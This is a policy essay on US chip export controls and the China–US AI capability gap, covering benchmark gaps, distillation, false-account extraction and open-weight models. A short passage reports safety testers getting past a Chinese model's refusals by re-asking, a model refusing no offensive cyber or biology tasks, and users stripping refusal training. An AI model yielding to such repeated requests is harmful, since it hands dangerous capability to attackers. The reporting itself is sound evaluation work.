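Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstates the result, because Kimi K3 still trailed frontier US models on cybersecurity in CAISI's preliminary comparison, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. CAISI's result is itself uncertain, because it used a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A model can lead in one kind of programming and lag in another, so a ranking on one skill is weak evidence of which model is more capable overall.

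### Why the gaps are shorter than the formula gives

With a k of 10, a g of 6 and a fixed number of chips, the formula gives 15 months. Much of the difference comes from the assumption of a fixed number of chips, since Chinese developers have been adding computing power too. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a check. On their scale, a tenfold cut in training computation lowers capability by:

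0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units

The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, from more computing power and better methods together. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and equally good methods, would therefore trail by:

0.39 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.7 years, or about 8 months

That is much closer to the measured gaps. The remaining difference is small enough that several causes could explain it.

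Training computation is a poor guide to the ability of any one model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Three months later, DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model that scored about the same on Epoch's index and took about an eighth of the computation to train. With a k of 8.25 and a g of 6, the formula would have given a lag of 14 months. Other pairs fit the formula better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5 came out.

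Distillation also helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI thinks it could let a follower use several times less computing power.

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is in ordinary use. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Testers measure the gap from the day a company releases a model, though the company may have used it internally for months before that.

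*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two measures of how far a follower trails the leader. Testers usually report the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The delay formula estimates the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two differ when the leader has just made a large advance.

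In 2026, Epoch's average gap of four months seems to have understated how long Chinese developers will need to catch up. The gap corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If Chinese developers take as long to gain 8 points as OpenAI did, they will need about twice as long as the reported gap to reach the current frontier. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large advances in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

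SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The controls will therefore look useless if the gap is measured late in a cycle and very effective if it is measured just after an advance.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of the controls. The controls may have worked even if the gap is short, because Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up. Epoch AI expects the gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of export controls.

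### The number of copies a country can run

A benchmark measures what one copy of a model can do, but many uses depend on how many copies can run at once. These uses include serving a whole economy, searching large amounts of software for flaws, and doing AI research.

**Illustration.** Suppose that a model runs on a server with eight H100s. If China devoted computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s to it, the model could run on:

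1,700,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 210,000 servers

A country with ten times the computing power could run it on 2.1 million. This difference remains even if both countries have the same model.

Cheaper models can offset part of the disadvantage. AISI estimated that an attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If prices reflected only computing power, China could run many more copies of DeepSeek's model per chip than of the others. But prices also include profit margins, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack.

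Chip controls can limit what China does on a national scale far better than they can keep a dangerous ability from small groups, because the number of copies of a model it can run hardly matters to a criminal group. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

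### Distillation

Chip controls also do little to limit distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, carried in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. For example:

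- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models.
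- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped to train a smaller model to organise such work.

The researchers published these projects openly, and the first includes few examples. The review shows that the practice is common, but it can't show how much the practice contributes to the performance of China's best models.

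#### Accusations and China's defence

American developers allege much larger and more secretive copying. In June 2026, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's answers, and that the activity continued in new forms when OpenAI tried to stop it. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that Google has published similar findings. All three companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their account records.

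American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Their defence is partly right, because distillation isn't illegal and developers in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so the clearer complaint is about breach of contract and false accounts.

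Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to copy American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. DeepSeek's published methods for saving computation support their view.

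#### What distillation can and can't do

Distillation takes very little computing power. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. At six operations per weight for each token, one pass over that material with a model of 32 billion weights needs:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

Running at 40 per cent of their advertised speed, the 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence could do this in about 45 minutes. The material is also easy to collect. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 29 million exchanges would yield 29 billion tokens.

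Before a model can learn from another model's answers, a developer must train it, which takes far more computation than the distillation itself. Smaller distilled models also retain less of the original model's ability. On a set of hard mathematics problems from the AIME competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models often recall fewer facts, and may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than in general use.

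Distillation, which trains a model to copy another model's answers, doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can check. Developers still need the chips and software for reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' advances.

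Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times without closing it. If it cuts the computing power needed to a third, the formula gives a saving at g = 6 of:

ln 3 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months

This is more than twice what China would gain from receiving every approved H200 and MI325X. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from its estimate of g, so the saving from distillation adds to the ordinary improvement in methods. The saving would shrink if American developers offered their best models only to selected customers.

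#### Proposed penalties

In April 2026, the White House called distillation a national security concern and promised action against foreign companies that exploit American models, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). That month, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract the abilities of American models. Officials would then have to consider adding these organisations to the Entity List or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The bill also encourages a centre where developers and the government can share information about extraction attempts.

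The House committee on China went further and wanted the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage and to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. On 23 July, shortly after Kimi K3 appeared, Bessent wrote that if distillation crossed into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

A listing would punish a company without stopping the practice, because it might not bar the company from querying American models. Sanctions could do more, because they can forbid Americans from dealing with the company at all. But a company that already uses thousands of false accounts could keep querying the models through them.

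The most direct defence is for American developers to detect and block the accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information for this purpose. An unnamed source said the companies' safeguards contributed to the delay of Zhipu's model, which is some evidence that this defence works.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American export law can do almost nothing to limit their spread, because the Export Administration Regulations don't cover published material. A later rule might make American companies stop hosting the model, but it couldn't stop someone in São Paulo or Lagos from using their own copy.

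The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

People may not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards to misuse it. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well below the best closed American models.

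As models become more efficient, chip controls do less to limit what users can do with them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. These cards can be exported to most of the world without a licence.

Chinese models are also spreading for commercial reasons. In 2025, CAISI linked DeepSeek's products to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. A year later, American business users were turning to open-weight models because the best closed ones cost too much, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

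Many of these users have good reasons for their choice, which lets them keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. The businesses that lost access to Fable in June 2026 lacked that last protection. Restricting American customers' use of Chinese models would take these benefits from lawful users, while an attacker could keep any copy it already had.

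The measures can now influence only models that developers have not yet published. A chip shortage may delay or weaken a developer's next model, and the developer may decide not to publish it. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Beijing could also discourage publication if it came to see the best models as a security risk, which would limit the spread of Chinese capabilities more than any American export rule would.

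### The case for and against controls

The four main positions on export controls make different predictions, and future evidence could support or weaken each of them.

#### Controls buy decisive time

Supporters of export controls such as Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, stress total computing power and argue that the United States should keep its lead during the years when AI could change the military and economic balance. A shorter delay can also be useful. AISI, writing about cyber defence rather than export controls, calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have equivalents.

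A widening gap would support this position. American companies are building data centres much faster than Chinese companies are. If the ratio of computing power rose from 10 to 30, the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues implies that the gap would grow from 8 months to about 12. If the gap stayed at 8 months or less, the difference in computing power would be delaying Chinese companies less than supporters expect.

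Whether the time gained is decisive depends on how people use it. The Firefox attacks suggest that defenders can waste even a good lead, because fixes existed but users had not received them. Evidence that hospitals, utilities and software companies were fixing security flaws much faster would strengthen the case that the time is decisive.

#### Controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Macchiavelli argued in the CSIS debate that export controls push China towards independence. If that is right, the United States gains some months but loses influence over China, which will no longer need American chips.

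The position would gain support if Huawei's output and quality improved faster than those of Chinese industries that can still import freely, and if Chinese developers began training leading models entirely on domestic chips. Liu and colleagues found that importers affected by the 2007 controls filed more patents, which gives the position some historical support.

When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips, China limited its own purchases to protect domestic chip makers. This suggests that China would seek independence in chips with or without American controls, and it is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that the controls drive that effort. The controls may still have made the effort more urgent. A long period of open sales that Beijing accepted would be a better test.

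#### Controls work only with allies

The Atlantic Council argues that restrictions on American AI developers alone accomplish little if Chinese companies can use subsidiaries elsewhere. It cites the example of spyware, which dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Some states never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so sellers moved.

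That example supports cooperation, but it also shows that an agreement with gaps can fail. The New York Fed found that suppliers in allied countries gained revenue after American listings, which is more direct evidence for this position.

Advanced AI chips are the main exception, because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States regulate them on its own, though it still needs other governments' help with inspections. The November 2026 rule will test whether American pressure on suppliers is enough. If the computing capacity rented by Chinese customers falls in South-east Asia, the pressure was enough unless that capacity reappears in Europe or elsewhere, in which case the United States needs more help from its allies.

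Allied controls would do little about Chinese open-weight models, because no ally has jurisdiction over the developers who publish them.

#### Controls should follow the user and not the country

The Atlantic Council also argues that rules naming only companies and countries go out of date as soon as companies reorganise. It wants governments to make resellers disclose who owns their customers, and to follow individuals as well as companies. An officer of a restricted company who starts a new firm would then attract scrutiny even if the new firm is not on any list. The Council would also extend outbound investment screening to offensive AI capabilities.

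This approach should burden fewer innocent users than the June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone. It would work best if most restricted use passed through a few companies that investigators could identify. The House committee on China found some evidence of this, naming three intermediaries and two software tools that gave Chinese companies and universities access to closed American models.

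Anthropic reported 25,000 false accounts, which suggests that ownership checks may miss many restricted users. If these users can create new identities faster than companies can check them, companies that rely on ownership records will mainly identify the users who are honest about who they are. An audit that traced a sample of blocked accounts to their real users would show whether honest or false identities are more common. Account checks don't apply to downloaded models, which people can run without an account.
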